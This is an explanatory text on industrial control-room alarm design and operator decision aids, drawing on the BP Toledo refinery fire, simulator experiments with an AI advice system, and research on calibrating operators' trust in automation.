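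The CSB considered the design's reliance on people to stop an overflow a serious weakness. The refinery's hazard studies had counted the operators' response to alarms as a safeguard, along with relief valves and furnace shutdown systems. The relief valves protected the gas plant tower from excess pressure but could not keep liquid out of the bypass pipe. The furnace systems could act only once liquid was in the fuel gas pipes. In 2016 the design team had dropped a proposal to close the naphtha valve automatically when the tower's level was high, because it considered a relief valve sufficient.

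The company had another chance to fix this in 2019, when naphtha entered the fuel gas drum by a similar route. That time the operators closed the valve before the naphtha reached the furnaces. The investigation's recommendations dealt only with a blockage in other equipment, so the company still depended on the operators to stop the naphtha in time.

The refinery's monthly alarm figures gave no better warning. In January and February 2022, the console averaged about five alarms an hour and met BP's targets. Even the day of the fire would have looked unremarkable in a monthly report. Alarm floods filled 68.75% of that day's ten-minute periods, including those after the fire, but that is only 2.3% of the periods in a 30-day month. In August, when the refinery was restarting equipment, floods filled 3.9% of the month's periods, and BP's guidance rated that as "improving", the middle of its three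 grades.

In June 2024 CSB made seven recommendations, which included asking the refinery's new owner, Ohio Refining Company, to install engineered controls against overfilling that do not rely solely on people, and to judge alarm performance by more than a monthly average. CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* from December 2024 records that the company now measures alarm floods daily and reviews every case in which a console exceeds a set number of alarms in ten minutes. The company had also reduced the load on the console involved in the fire, and CSB closed the alarm recommendation as acceptably met.

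CSB also asked ISA to add targets for individual alarm floods to ISA-18.2, including a peak rate. ISA had already started revising the standard in 2022. CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2025) still listed the request as open in May 2025, but CSB had accepted ISA's plan and timetable. Until the standard changes, a company can meet its flood target without setting a limit on how severe a single flood may be.

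### Removing and ranking alarms

The most direct remedy is to remove alarms that need no action. In alarm rationalisation, a team asks what the operator should do about each alarm and how soon, and deletes any for which it has no good answer. Old control panels limited the number of alarms because each one needed its own light and wiring, but engineers can add alarms to modern software at almost no cost.

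Information that needs no prompt response can go into a log or onto a separate display. ISA-18.2 gives the example of an alarm that only prompts the operator to pass a message to someone else. If less than 2% of a model's warnings are true, they may also belong on a separate display, unless the danger is severe enough to justify checking every one.

Engineers can also stop one condition from setting off the same alarm repeatedly. With a deadband, an alarm that sounds at 200 degrees might reset only when the temperature falls below 195, so small swings around the limit do not trigger it again. With a delay, the alarm sounds only after the reading has stayed beyond the limit for a few seconds.

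CSB suggests that wider use of these two techniques at Toledo would have made the flood more manageable. The alarm counts only partly support this. In the 75 minutes before the fire, 203 different alarms sounded a total of 765 times, and the six most frequent accounted for 47% of those soundings. If each of those six had sounded only once, the rate would still have been about 55 in 10 minutes. If all 203 had sounded only once, the rate would have been 27 in 10 minutes, which EEMUA 191 rates as hard to cope with.

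Removing an alarm can hide a clue that operators need only in unusual situations. The alarm for high flow into the fuel gas drum repeated so often that a team looking for nuisance alarms might have deleted it, although it was the best clue to the source. Deadbands and delays carry smaller risks of the same kind. A delay can hide a brief but real excursion, and it leaves the operator less time to respond.

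After the company removes the unnecessary alarms, it can rank the rest by how severe the consequence would be and how much time is left to prevent it. An alarm that comes eight minutes before a vessel bursts would outrank one that comes two hours before a pump is damaged. The system can then use colours or tones to make urgent alarms stand out.

Ranking does not reduce the number of alarms, and it can fail in a severe alarm flood. The fuel gas drum's high-level alarm had a high priority and the matching colour, yet it went unanswered for at least six minutes. Engineers also assign ranks in advance, usually by considering one fault at a time. High flow in a pipe that normally carries gas might reasonably be given a low rank, and an operator who worked strictly from the top of the list would reach it last.

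### Suppressing and grouping alarms

When staff shut down a unit on purpose, many of its alarms stop being useful. A stopped pump, for example, should show no flow, so a low-flow alarm is unnecessary. Engineers can program the system to recognise the plant's state and suppress alarms that do not apply, or change their limits. This can remove many alarms when a shutdown would otherwise cause a flood of them.

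The alarm system may have the wrong state for a unit. Staff at Toledo regarded the gas plant as bypassed, but its connection to the fuel gas drum was still open. A rule that suppressed the alarms of any bypassed unit would have silenced the high-level alarms in the gas plant tower before anyone could shelve them. A safer rule would treat the tower as out of use only while measurements showed no liquid flowing into it. The alarms would have come back into service when the operators opened the valve at 5:41.

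EEMUA includes a sample hazard study for suppression, in which a team reviews the plant's operating modes and each alarm the company plans to suppress. The study should also cover what happens if the suppression fails to end. The disabled gas detector alarm at Toledo shows why operators need a list of alarms that are not working, so that they don't mistake an alarm's silence for a safe reading.

Grouping deals with the many alarms that can follow from one fault. If the cooling pump on the reactor stops, the operator may get separate alarms for low flow, high temperature and high pressure. Software that links these alarms to the stopped pump can show a single line, "cooling pump stopped", and list the others beneath it. The links can come from fixed rules, a model of the process, or patterns learned from past alarms.

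Such a group can hide a second fault or a consequence that needs its own response. At Toledo, software might have placed the fuel gas drum's alarm under "crude tower upset". That would have been partly correct, because the upset had led the operators to open the valve, but bringing the tower under control would not have closed it. The display should keep an alarm separate if it requires a different action, even when the cause is the same.

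A display of flows into and out of each vessel can help operators find a cause without the software having to identify it. The CSB had recommended one to BP after an overfilled tower led to an explosion that killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005. At Toledo, such a display could have shown naphtha entering the gas plant tower with no way out at the bottom.

### Warning before a limit is crossed

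A predictive alarm sounds when a forecast shows that a variable will cross its limit. In the simplest version, the software divides the distance to the limit by the current rate of change. If a reactor with a limit of 200 degrees is at 180 and its temperature is rising by four degrees a minute, it will reach the limit in five minutes. A learned model can base its forecast on several variables.

Forecasting gives operators more time to act, but it also produces more false alarms. A temperature may rise quickly for a minute and then level off as the control system corrects it. The further ahead the software forecasts, the more often something will happen to prevent the predicted danger. The base-rate calculation applies here too, so most warnings of a rare danger will be false unless the false alarm rate is extremely low.

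Bad measurements can make a forecast too optimistic. After the Toledo operators opened the valve, the flow meter read 18,700 barrels a day, the top of its range. The new owner later estimated that the valve could pass up to 30,000. A forecast based on the meter could therefore have overestimated the time left before the overflow. Software can reduce this risk by flagging any forecast that depends on a reading at the limit of the instrument's range.

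A predictive alarm can also look useless because it worked. If the operator responds and the temperature never reaches its limit, the record shows a warning followed by no danger. A company that counts every such case as a false alarm may remove the alarms that helped most. Reviewers need to know whether the operator acted, and to estimate what would have happened if the operator had not.

Operators may also take a predictive alarm's silence as a sign of safety, even though the model's training data may not include the fault that is developing. The ordinary fixed-limit alarm should therefore stay in place as a backup. To avoid worsening alarm floods, the system can show both alarms as one entry that becomes more urgent when the variable crosses its limit.

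## Designing the advice shown to the operator

An alarm shows that something is wrong, but the operator still has to find the cause and choose a response. A decision aid does part of this work by diagnosing the plant's state or recommending an action. Researchers in Turin and Dublin, including Abbas and colleagues, have studied one such aid closely on their simulated formaldehyde plant. The aid helped people handle simple faults faster, but it may also have weakened their understanding of what the plant was doing.

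### From a measured flow to a recommended setting

*Experiment data* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulator of a plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and air. The simulator has six plant sections and 80 alarms, some of them deliberate nuisances. Two of the three test scenarios concern the methanol storage tank. A pump draws liquid out of the tank, and nitrogen flows in to fill the space. If the nitrogen stops while the pump keeps running, the pressure falls and the tank can implode.

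At a constant temperature, the pressure is proportional to the mass of nitrogen divided by the volume it fills. Suppose the gas fills 20 cubic metres at one atmosphere, the pump removes 4 cubic metres of liquid an hour, and no nitrogen enters. In the simulator, the plant shuts down when the pressure falls to 0.97 atmospheres. This happens when the gas has expanded to 20 / 0.97, or about 20.6 cubic metres, which takes roughly nine minutes. Halving the pump's flow would double that time. The operator can therefore protect the tank by restoring the nitrogen or by slowing the pump.

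The main part of the aid is a dynamic influence diagram, a network of probabilities that links measurements, possible faults, actions and consequences over time. The researchers built it mostly from the plant's physical equations. In the first scenario, the automatic control of the nitrogen valve fails. The diagram predicts a flow of about 4 cubic metres an hour when the control is on automatic, but the measured flow is much lower. The automatic setting and the low flow conflict because they would be very unlikely to occur together in a healthy plant. The software then checks whether assuming a particular fault would remove the conflict. Assuming a failed control valve removes it, so the software gives that fault as the diagnosis.

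Next, the software forecasts the tank's condition for the coming ten minutes, one minute at a time, and compares the possible actions by their expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ U(a, h) × P(h | a, e)

Here a is an action, h is a possible outcome, e is the evidence from the plant, and U is the value of the outcome, which is negative for a loss. Suppose an implosion would cost $1 million, roughly the figure the researchers used for a tank explosion. If an implosion is 30% likely with the control left on automatic and 1% likely with the flow set by hand to between 4 and 7 cubic metres an hour, the expected losses are $300,000 and $10,000, so the software recommends the manual setting.

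The diagram produces a range because finer steps would make its probability tables too large to compute in time. The operator has to enter a single number, so the aid also includes a reinforcement learning agent, a program that learned by trial and error which settings keep the process closest to its targets. In this scenario the agent's value was 5.6 cubic metres an hour. The software uses the agent's value only if it lies within the diagram's range, as 5.6 does. If the value had been 9, which is outside the range, the diagram's range would have taken precedence. The operator sees the fault, its possible consequences and a short list of steps, in this case switching the valve to manual and setting it to 5.6.

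The range check can catch a setting that is out of range, but not a wrong diagnosis. In the second scenario, the main nitrogen supply fails, which also makes the flow too low, and the software at first diagnoses a control valve fault again. Ten seconds later the conflict remains, so the software changes its diagnosis and recommends starting the backup supply and, because that takes two minutes, reducing the pump's power in the meantime. A faulty flow meter could produce the same conflict while the nitrogen was flowing normally, and a setting of 5.6 would still pass the range check.

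In the third, harder scenario, the control of a cooling water system fails, manual control does not help, and the operator faces an alarm flood. The aid recommends calling the supervisor, who sends a field worker, and it suggests cooling settings that keep the reactor from overheating until the repair. The researchers considered a model of the whole plant infeasible, so they built a separate, smaller model for this scenario. The experiments therefore strongly favoured the aid, because they tested it only on faults that its designers had prepared it for.

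### Faster responses, but less awareness?

In a comparison the team published in 2024, 23 people worked without the aid and 25 with it. Most were students. The performance figures cover 21 people from each group. Those with the aid reacted faster and corrected the fault sooner in the first two scenarios, but the groups did not differ significantly in the third.

The researchers measured situation awareness in two ways. For the situation present assessment method (SPAM), they asked participants questions during the scenario and scored the answers from 1 to 5. The aided group scored significantly lower overall. For the situation awareness rating technique (SART), participants rated themselves after each scenario, and the two groups' ratings did not differ.

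SART may have missed a real loss of awareness. Its score is

U − (D − S)

where U is how well participants think they understood the situation, D is how demanding they found it, and S is how much attention they had available. Suppose a participant's ratings add up to 15 for understanding, 12 for demand and 14 for attention, giving a score of 17. If an aid makes the task seem simpler and the demand rating falls to 9, the score rises to 20, although the participant understands no more than before. People also cannot report what they failed to notice.

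The SPAM result also has a serious weakness, because participants with and without the aid got different questions, and the timing also differed. *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) reports that the unaided group had to say which of two alarms to check first, and why, while the aided group had to say what the decision support system was about. Later, the unaided group had to explain why an alarm had sounded, and the aided group had to describe the aid's suggestion. According to *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024), most participants got their first question around the sixth minute, but the aided group could get it as early as the second.

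A lower score could therefore mean that the aided group knew less about the plant, or that its questions were harder to answer well. The team attributes the lower score to over-reliance, since working through a full procedure takes longer but teaches the operator more about the situation. This is plausible and fits Bainbridge's argument about people who only watch, but confirming it would require asking both groups the same questions at comparable moments. Abbas and colleagues report increased situation awareness with the aid, so the team's own papers conflict on the direction of the effect.

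The evidence that the aid reduced workload is also weak. The researchers used the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire with six ratings. The overall score did not differ between the groups, and only the frustration rating was lower with the aid. The aided group also had a lower heart rate, but the difference was of borderline significance. *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2025) analysed data from 41 people and adjusted for each person's baseline. It found no significant difference in heart rate, but the aided group's pupils were 0.2 to 0.3 millimetres narrower during critical alarms, which can indicate less mental effort. The aid probably made the work less frustrating and perhaps less effortful, but it did not clearly reduce the workload that people reported.

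### What each kind of support added

An aid is usually introduced alongside other changes to the control room, and a before-and-after comparison can credit the aid with their effects. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) separate the aid's effects from those of other changes by comparing four set-ups. The first group had paper procedures and an alarm list entirely in white. The second had the same procedures, but its alarms were coloured yellow, orange or red by priority. The third had ranked alarms and on-screen procedures, and the fourth also had the AI aid. The researchers recruited 92 people, analysed data from 87, and compared each group with the one before it.

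| Support added | Valve control failure | Nitrogen supply failure | Cooling failure with alarm flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked alarms | Fewer alarms, more of them acknowledged | No significant difference | Fewer failures, longer control of the reactor, less accurate settings |
| On-screen procedures | Faster response | Fewer poor performances, but also fewer of the best | Fewer alarms acknowledged |
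| AI advice | Faster reaction and recovery, fewer alarms | Faster and more accurate, with milder consequences | More alarms acknowledged |

Ranked alarms helped most in the hardest scenario, even though the number of alarms stayed about the same. Although ranking was not enough at Toledo, here it seems to have helped people who otherwise had no way to tell which alarm mattered. Amazu and colleagues observed that some participants with white alarms followed the wrong procedure, failed, and only then found the right one.

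Moving the procedures from paper to a screen changed little. A screen can save the operator from leafing through a booklet, but the steps in this experiment were the same.

The AI advice had its clearest effect on speed, but it did not significantly reduce failures in any scenario. In the first scenario, nearly everyone succeeded anyway, so there was little room to improve. In the third, where many people failed, the advice significantly affected only the number of alarms people acknowledged.

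*Managing the unexpected* also fits two statistical models to the results, mainly to predict when operators will fail. The models give very different estimates of success in the alarm flood scenario:

| Set-up | Bayesian network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| White alarms, paper procedures | 22% | 31% |
| Ranked alarms, paper procedures | 52% | 38% |
| Ranked alarms, on-screen procedures | 36% | 43% |
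| Ranked alarms, on-screen procedures, AI advice | 31% | 45% |

Amazu and colleagues conclude from the Bayesian network that paper procedures with ranked alarms may be best in complex situations, but the logistic regression ranks the AI set-up first. One likely reason is that the regression's single coefficient for the type of set-up can represent a steady improvement from the first set-up to the fourth, but not a peak at the second. Neither ranking is a safe basis for choosing equipment, especially since the direct comparison of paper and on-screen procedures found no significant difference in failures.

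### How much weight the experiments can bear

The 2024 and 2025 comparisons almost certainly share participants and so do not independently confirm the aid's effect on speed. They used the same simulator, scenarios and aid. *Experiment data* describes a single pool of 92 people whose fourth group used that aid. The 2024 performance figures cover 21 people with the aid and 21 without, which matches the sizes of the fourth and third groups in the 2025 analysis. One account reports recruiting 25 aided participants and the other 23, but the safest reading is that both analyse largely the same experiment.

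The number of statistical tests is another problem. A result usually counts as significant if chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 5% of the time. The tables in *Managing the unexpected* contain 96 comparisons between neighbouring groups, so about five would look significant even if no form of support had any effect. The tables report 25 significant differences. Chance is unlikely to explain all of them, but it could explain some.

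Dividing the 5% threshold by the number of tests lowers it to about 0.05%. Only eight results in the tables meet this threshold, all of them for the AI advice in the two easier scenarios, and most of them measure speed. The benefit of ranked alarms for failures in the alarm flood does not meet it, with a p-value of 3.4%. This correction is harsh because many of the measures overlap and the tests are not independent, but it is still a reasonable way to rank confidence in the results. The aid's effect on speed is well supported for these participants, while the effects of ranked alarms and on-screen procedures are tentative.

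All participants also did the scenarios in the same order, from easiest to hardest. By the third scenario, they had more practice but were probably more tired, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effects of difficulty and order.

The participants were mostly master's students in chemical engineering, with an average age of 25. They watched a five-minute video and had 30 to 45 minutes of training. An aid may help novices like these more than it would help experienced operators, who already know what a low nitrogen flow usually means. It could also affect experienced operators' awareness differently, since they already have a mental model of the plant. The experiments cannot show in which direction the results would change with experienced operators.

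Recruiting experts is possible but harder. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* describes an experiment on power grid operation in a replica control room at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States. The researchers sought people with substantial experience of real-time grid operation. Pandemic restrictions led them to study one participant at a time rather than a full team, so the experiment lacked teamwork despite its realistic setting.

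### What people did with the advice

Participants in the AI group used the aid in different ways, which the average scores do not show. Many preferred the ordinary on-screen procedures, and some turned to the aid only when they realised they had no time for the full procedure. Several did not notice the suggestion at first. Others followed it but skipped a crucial step and failed to solve the problem.

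Amazu and colleagues found that when the aid's short list of steps and the full procedure were on the screen together, people who tried to follow both sometimes thought they conflicted and stopped using the aid. A designer can prevent much of this by showing the list as part of the procedure, for example by highlighting the recommended steps within it. If the aid leaves out a check because the sensors have already confirmed it, the screen should show that too, or a careful operator may think the omission is a mistake.

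Participants were also often unsure whether an action had worked, and some abandoned the right response for a wrong one. Suppose, for example, that the pressure in the fictional tank has fallen to 0.98 atmospheres and the operator sets the nitrogen flow to 5.6 cubic metres an hour while the pump removes 4. The nitrogen flow exceeds the pump's by only 1.6 cubic metres an hour, so the pressure takes about 15 minutes to return to one atmosphere. An operator who expects a quick recovery could easily conclude after two minutes that the setting was wrong. Advice should therefore state what the operator will see next and how long it will take, not just instruct them to "monitor for a while".

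Small details of the screen mattered as well. One participant pressed the emergency shutdown button while trying to close a window, because both buttons were blue.

To prevent over-reliance, Amazu and colleagues recommend hiding the aid's suggestions until the operator asks for them, and encouraging operators to use their own judgment first. They did not compare this arrangement with the one they used in their study. It would probably keep operators more involved, but they would lose some speed, which is the aid's best-supported benefit. It also wouldn't help operators who have missed the fault, because they wouldn't know to ask.

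When the software shows its recommendation should depend on the process safety time. If a fault takes an hour to become dangerous, the software can show the conflicting measurements at once and let the operator work out a response before it shows its own. If the operator has only a few minutes, the software should immediately show its recommended action, next to the one or two readings that would show if the diagnosis is wrong.

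### Showing the plant's limits instead of an answer

Some displays give no advice but make the problem easier to see. After Texas City, for example, the CSB recommended a display of the flows into and out of each vessel. Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen developed ecological interface design, a general method for designing such displays. The designer works out the physical relations and limits that govern the plant, such as the conservation of mass and energy, and draws them so that the operator can see when one no longer holds.

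For the methanol tank, an ordinary screen might show the nitrogen flow, pump flow and pressure as three separate numbers. An ecological display could draw the gas entering and the liquid leaving as two bars on the same scale, joined by a line. The line is level in normal running. If the nitrogen fails, the line tilts and the pressure marker next to it begins to move toward the shutdown limit. The operator can see both remedies, since either raising the gas bar or lowering the liquid bar would level the line again.

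An ecological display's main attraction is that it doesn't need a list of faults. A leak missing from the influence diagram would still upset the balance between what enters the tank, what leaves it and what stays inside. Much of the early experimental support came from DURESS, a small simulation of heated water tanks, in which people with ecological displays generally diagnosed faults better than people with conventional ones. A whole plant has many more relations to draw, and somebody has to work out each one. The display also depends on accurate sensors. If the flow meter is wrong, the line tilts even without a leak, although a steady pressure would then suggest to the operator that the meter is at fault.

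An ecological display leaves the diagnosis to the operator, so it suits slow or unfamiliar problems better than a fault with a two-minute limit. The display and the decision aid can also be used together. If the aid recommends more nitrogen, the operator can glance at the balance on the display to check that the tank lacks nitrogen.

"What if" forecasts fall between the two. Before acting, the operator selects a possible action and sees its predicted effect. For the fictional tank with no nitrogen, one curve would reach the shutdown limit in nine minutes, and a second, with the pump's flow halved, would reach it in about 18. The Turin and Dublin researchers suggest adding such a display, since their influence diagram already computes forecasts for different actions.

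The predicted curves would stay useful after the operator acts. If the pressure follows the predicted slow recovery, the operator has a reason to wait, and if it departs from the curve, the diagnosis may be wrong. But a forecast can look more certain than it is. If it is based on the wrong fault, the curve for every option will be wrong, so the display should show the assumed fault and let the operator change it.

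### Advice from language models

Operators can ask a language model questions in ordinary words, which neither the influence diagram nor an ecological display allows. The model could find the procedure for a rare alarm, summarise what the last shift did to a pump, or explain why the aid recommends a certain setting. It can also draw on maintenance records and logbooks, which are hard to fit into a network of probabilities.

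The same flexibility makes a language model's output harder to check. The influence diagram can recommend only actions that its designers included, and its range limits the value that the learning agent supplies. A language model can produce a fluent instruction for the wrong valve. CISA and its partners advise against using such models for safety decisions, but a designer can still use them in a supporting role. For the tank, the diagram could supply the diagnosis and the range, and the language model could put them into words and link to the written procedure. Before the operator sees the text, ordinary software would check that every valve name and number in it matches the diagram's output. This check would catch an invented setting but not a misleading explanation of a correct one.

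Text also takes time to read. At about 240 words a minute, a 150-word answer takes nearly 40 seconds, about a third of the two minutes available in the plant described earlier. During a fast upset, the model should give the action and the reading to check in one line, and leave the explanation for afterward. Longer conversations are better suited to shift handovers, training and slow faults.

Companies already offer AI assistants for control rooms, such as Honeywell's Experion Operations Assistant for operators who use its control systems. The formaldehyde experiments tested a research prototype, so they are not evidence for or against any commercial product. A supplier's figure for how many minutes before an alarm its assistant gives a warning is self-reported and covers only one part of performance. A plant considering such a product also needs to know how often the advice is wrong. It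 should ask for an independent comparison of operators with and without the assistant, using faults that the supplier did not choose.

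## Matching the operator's trust to the system's reliability

When a decision aid is right nine times out of ten, the operator still has to work out which recommendations are wrong. Doing this well takes calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches how reliable the system is in the situation at hand. Calibrating operators' trust is much harder than just raising or lowering it.

### Trust as an attitude, reliance as behaviour

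*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, gives one of the two most cited definitions of trust in this field. It treats trust as an attitude in which a person expects a machine, or another person, to help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. This attitude is distinct from reliance, which is behaviour such as following a recommendation or leaving a controller on automatic.

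Whether an operator relies on a decision aid depends on time pressure and perceived risk as well as trust. An operator who trusts the aid may still not open it if that would take longer than the time left. During an alarm flood, an operator may follow an aid they doubt because they have no time to form a different view. *Trust Us* proposes a model in which people weigh their trust against the risk before they decide to depend on a system, so an operator might accept the aid's advice on a pump setting but check its advice on a shutdown.

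In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley named two ways reliance goes wrong. Misuse is relying on automation too much, and disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. They illustrate disuse with paper mill operators who rejected automatic controllers, so the mills lost much of the benefit.

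Parasuraman and Riley divide the effects of misuse into failures of monitoring and biased decisions, now commonly called complacency and automation bias. A complacent operator at the reactor does not check the cooling flow because the model's output is "high safety". An operator with automation bias sees that the flow is low but still believes the model. Making the readings more prominent might help the complacent operator but would do little for the biased one, who has already seen them.

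Designers are also at fault. Parasuraman and Riley also use the term "abuse", for the kind of design Bainbridge criticised, which leaves people with whatever the automation does not do. They argue that such design encourages both misuse and disuse.

An operator's trust can also be right on average and still be of little use. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time in steady running and 60% of the time during start-up, and start-ups make up a tenth of its use, so its overall accuracy is about 92%. An operator who always assumes 92% is close to correct in steady running but far too trusting during start-up. Lee and See call this poor resolution, because large changes in capability produce only small changes in trust. They also distinguish trust in a whole system from trust in one of its functions. For example, the same model might detect a failed pump reliably but often be wrong about a leak.

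### How false alarms and misses change behaviour

Alarm researchers use "reliance" in a narrower sense. In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler define compliance as the tendency to act when an alert appears, and reliance as the tendency not to act when there is none. In principle, compliance should depend on how often warnings are true, and reliance on how often the situation is safe when there is no warning. These rates can differ greatly. In the earlier base-rate calculation, under 2% of the model's warnings were true, but only about one minute in a million without a warning was unsafe, so an operator could reasonably doubt the model's warnings and still trust it when it gave none.

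In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested whether people keep the two separate. They had 32 students use a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. In half of the 80 trials, the gauge left its safe range and the student had to press a key. One group had no alarm, another had a perfect alarm, and the other two had alarms that were wrong in 32 trials. All the errors were false alarms in one of these groups and misses in the other.

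| | No alarm | Perfect alarm | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response time when a true alarm sounded | 0.91 s* | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |
| Agreed with true alarms | – | 96% | 93% | 100% |
| Agreed with false alarms | – | – | 35% | – |
| Agreed with correct silence | – | 93% | 92% | 82% |
| Agreed with silence during a failure | – | – | – | 5% |

*In the matching trials, without an alarm.

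False alarms made students about four times slower to respond to a true alarm, and slower than students with no alarm at all. These students still agreed with 93% of the true alarms, apparently after checking the gauge each time. Students whose alarm sometimes missed failures responded at once when it sounded, but they kept watching the gauge when it was silent and caught nearly all the failures it missed.

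Watching the gauge took attention away from the joystick. The average tracking error was 182 in the group with misses and at most 131 in the groups with a perfect alarm or no alarm. It was 243 in the group with false alarms, even though their alarm never missed a failure and they had no reason to watch the gauge while the alarm was silent. False alarms therefore damaged both compliance and reliance. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms lower trust in the whole system because they are so noticeable, while a miss can go unnoticed.

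The conclusion that false alarms do more harm than misses is a weak basis for setting the threshold of a plant alarm. It comes from an experiment with only about eight students in each group, who knew in advance which kind of error to expect. The students could also make up for a miss by reading one gauge, but an operator may have no such check if only the model can detect the danger. However, the test of false alarms was too mild, because more than half of the alarms in the false-alarm group were true, a far higher share than a plant can expect for a rare danger.

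Parasuraman and Riley also name false alarms as a common cause of disuse. They attribute many false alarms to designers who set the trade-off between false alarms and misses without considering how rare the condition being detected is.

### When a warning deserves action

Whether to act on a warning depends on what each mistake would cost, as well as on how likely the warning is to be true. Let p be the probability that it is true, C_false the cost of acting needlessly, and C_miss the cost of failing to act on a real danger. Ignoring the warning has an expected cost of p × C_miss, and acting on it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false. Acting is cheaper when

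p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a needless shutdown costs $0.2 million and a missed event costs $20 million, the threshold for shutting down is a probability of 0.2 / 20.2, or about 1%. An operator should then shut the plant down on a warning that has a 2% chance of being true, even though 49 out of 50 such warnings will be false.

Suppose such a warning comes about once a week, or 50 times a year, and one of the 50 is true. Needless shutdowns cost $9.8 million a year if the operator shuts down every time, while never shutting down costs $20 million. But ignoring the warnings can seem better to the operator, because each needless shutdown is a visible loss and ignoring a warning usually has no consequence. There is an even chance that 34 warnings in a row will all be false, and an operator who ignored them would then have eight months of evidence that the warnings mean nothing.

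The probability that a warning is true depends on whether engineers count minutes or episodes. The earlier model gave 9.5 true and 526 false warnings a year, each lasting a minute, so 1.8% of warnings were true, which is above the threshold. If all ten unsafe minutes belong to one incident and the false warnings are all separate, only one warning episode in 527 is true, or 0.2%, and acting on every warning would be a mistake. If a drifting sensor groups the false warnings into 50 episodes, the figure rises to 2% again. Because the costs relate to incidents, engineers should count episodes when they calculate the probability.

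Operators can usually check a warning before they act on it. Suppose a check gives the right answer nine times out of ten, whether the warning is true or false. If 2% of warnings are true, the expected cost per warning is about $60,000 with the check, compared with $196,000 for always shutting down and $400,000 for always ignoring the warning. When the check finds no fault, the chance that the warning is true falls to 0.2%, so the operator can dismiss it. A quick glance that is right only six times out of ten would lower the chance to just 1.3%, and the operator should still shut down. Finding nothing wrong therefore justifies continuing only if the check would probably have found a real fault.

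A cheaper response also lowers the threshold. If turning down the feed would prevent the same event and would cost only $10,000 when unnecessary, it is worth doing whenever the event's probability is above 0.05%. C_false should include the dangers of stopping and restarting the plant as well as the lost production, because those dangers can make a shutdown less attractive.

No operator can work this out during an upset, so the company should do it in advance and turn the result into an instruction, such as "cut the feed unless the cooling flow is normal on both meters".

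### Whether people and AI decide better together

People often follow wrong advice and discount correct advice. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises examples of both from medicine. In one experiment, radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45%, with a smaller drop among more experienced radiologists. In another experiment, AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance because the radiologists gave them too little weight.

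*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024, Nature Human Behaviour) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that compared people, AI and the two together. The experiments were published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Hedges' g is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. The loss appeared in tasks where people chose among set options, which resemble most decisions about a warning.

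The result depended on whether the people or the AI performed better alone. In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues cite, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. They were right 55% of the time alone, the AI was right 73% of the time, and together they reached 69%. When the task was identifying birds, people scored 81% alone, the AI again scored 73%, and together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI. If so, operators will improve a model's judgment most on faults they understand well, and may worsen it on subtle combinations of readings that only the model can interpret.

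Newer systems have not removed this gap. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to search for studies of generative AI and extract their results. The October 2026 run covered 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but in the 171 results where the AI was also tested alone, the combination did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone (g = −0.35). Experiments that divided the work into separate parts for the person and the AI had better results on both measures.

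The 2026 analysis excluded simple predictive models and rule-based aids, so it applies more to a language-model assistant than to a model that estimates safety from sensors. Both analyses also average over tasks with very different stakes. Neither shows that a plant would be safer without its operator, who also has to deal with faults that no experiment included. But both give a company good reason to measure how well the model performs alone before assuming that having a person approve its output improves the results.

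### Confidence displays, explanations and training

In the 2024 analysis, showing people how confident the model was made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. In a 2020 experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, confidence scores led people to follow the AI more when it was more likely to be right, but joint decisions did not become more accurate. The experiment suggests that a person needs to know something the AI doesn't to benefit from a low score. "Medium safety, 55% confidence" helps an operator who can call a field worker to look at the pump, but is of little use to one who has only the same sensor readings as the model.

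Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect of explanations in 2024, but in the 2026 analysis people gained more from AI that explained its output (p = 0.002). The systems were different, and the newer finding is exploratory, since experiments with explanations may also have differed in other ways. The gain was also measured against people working alone, and people can beat that baseline without better calibrating their trust. If an AI is right 90% of the time and a person 70%, an explanation that persuades the person to always agree will raise their score to 90%, even if it is nonsense. *Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries* (Bach, Kristiansen and colleagues, 2023) lists excessive faith in explanations as a form of overreliance.

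Like a recommendation, an explanation should point to readings that the operator can check quickly. For example, the system should display "Cooling flow is 40% below what this pump speed should give" rather than a chart that ranks 30 sensors by their influence on the model.

Training operators on a system's errors has a more direct link to process control. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) gave 24 engineering students a decision aid for diagnosing faults in a simulated life-support system. Those who had met failures of the aid during training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly, though some still followed a false diagnosis. However, in *To Err Is AI!* (2024), an experiment with 234 people, participants who examined an AI's mistakes came to rely on it less without getting better at telling good advice from bad. A general warning that the model makes mistakes can only lower trust, so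 training should teach the conditions in which the model fails, such as start-up or a stuck flow meter, and include cases where it is right.

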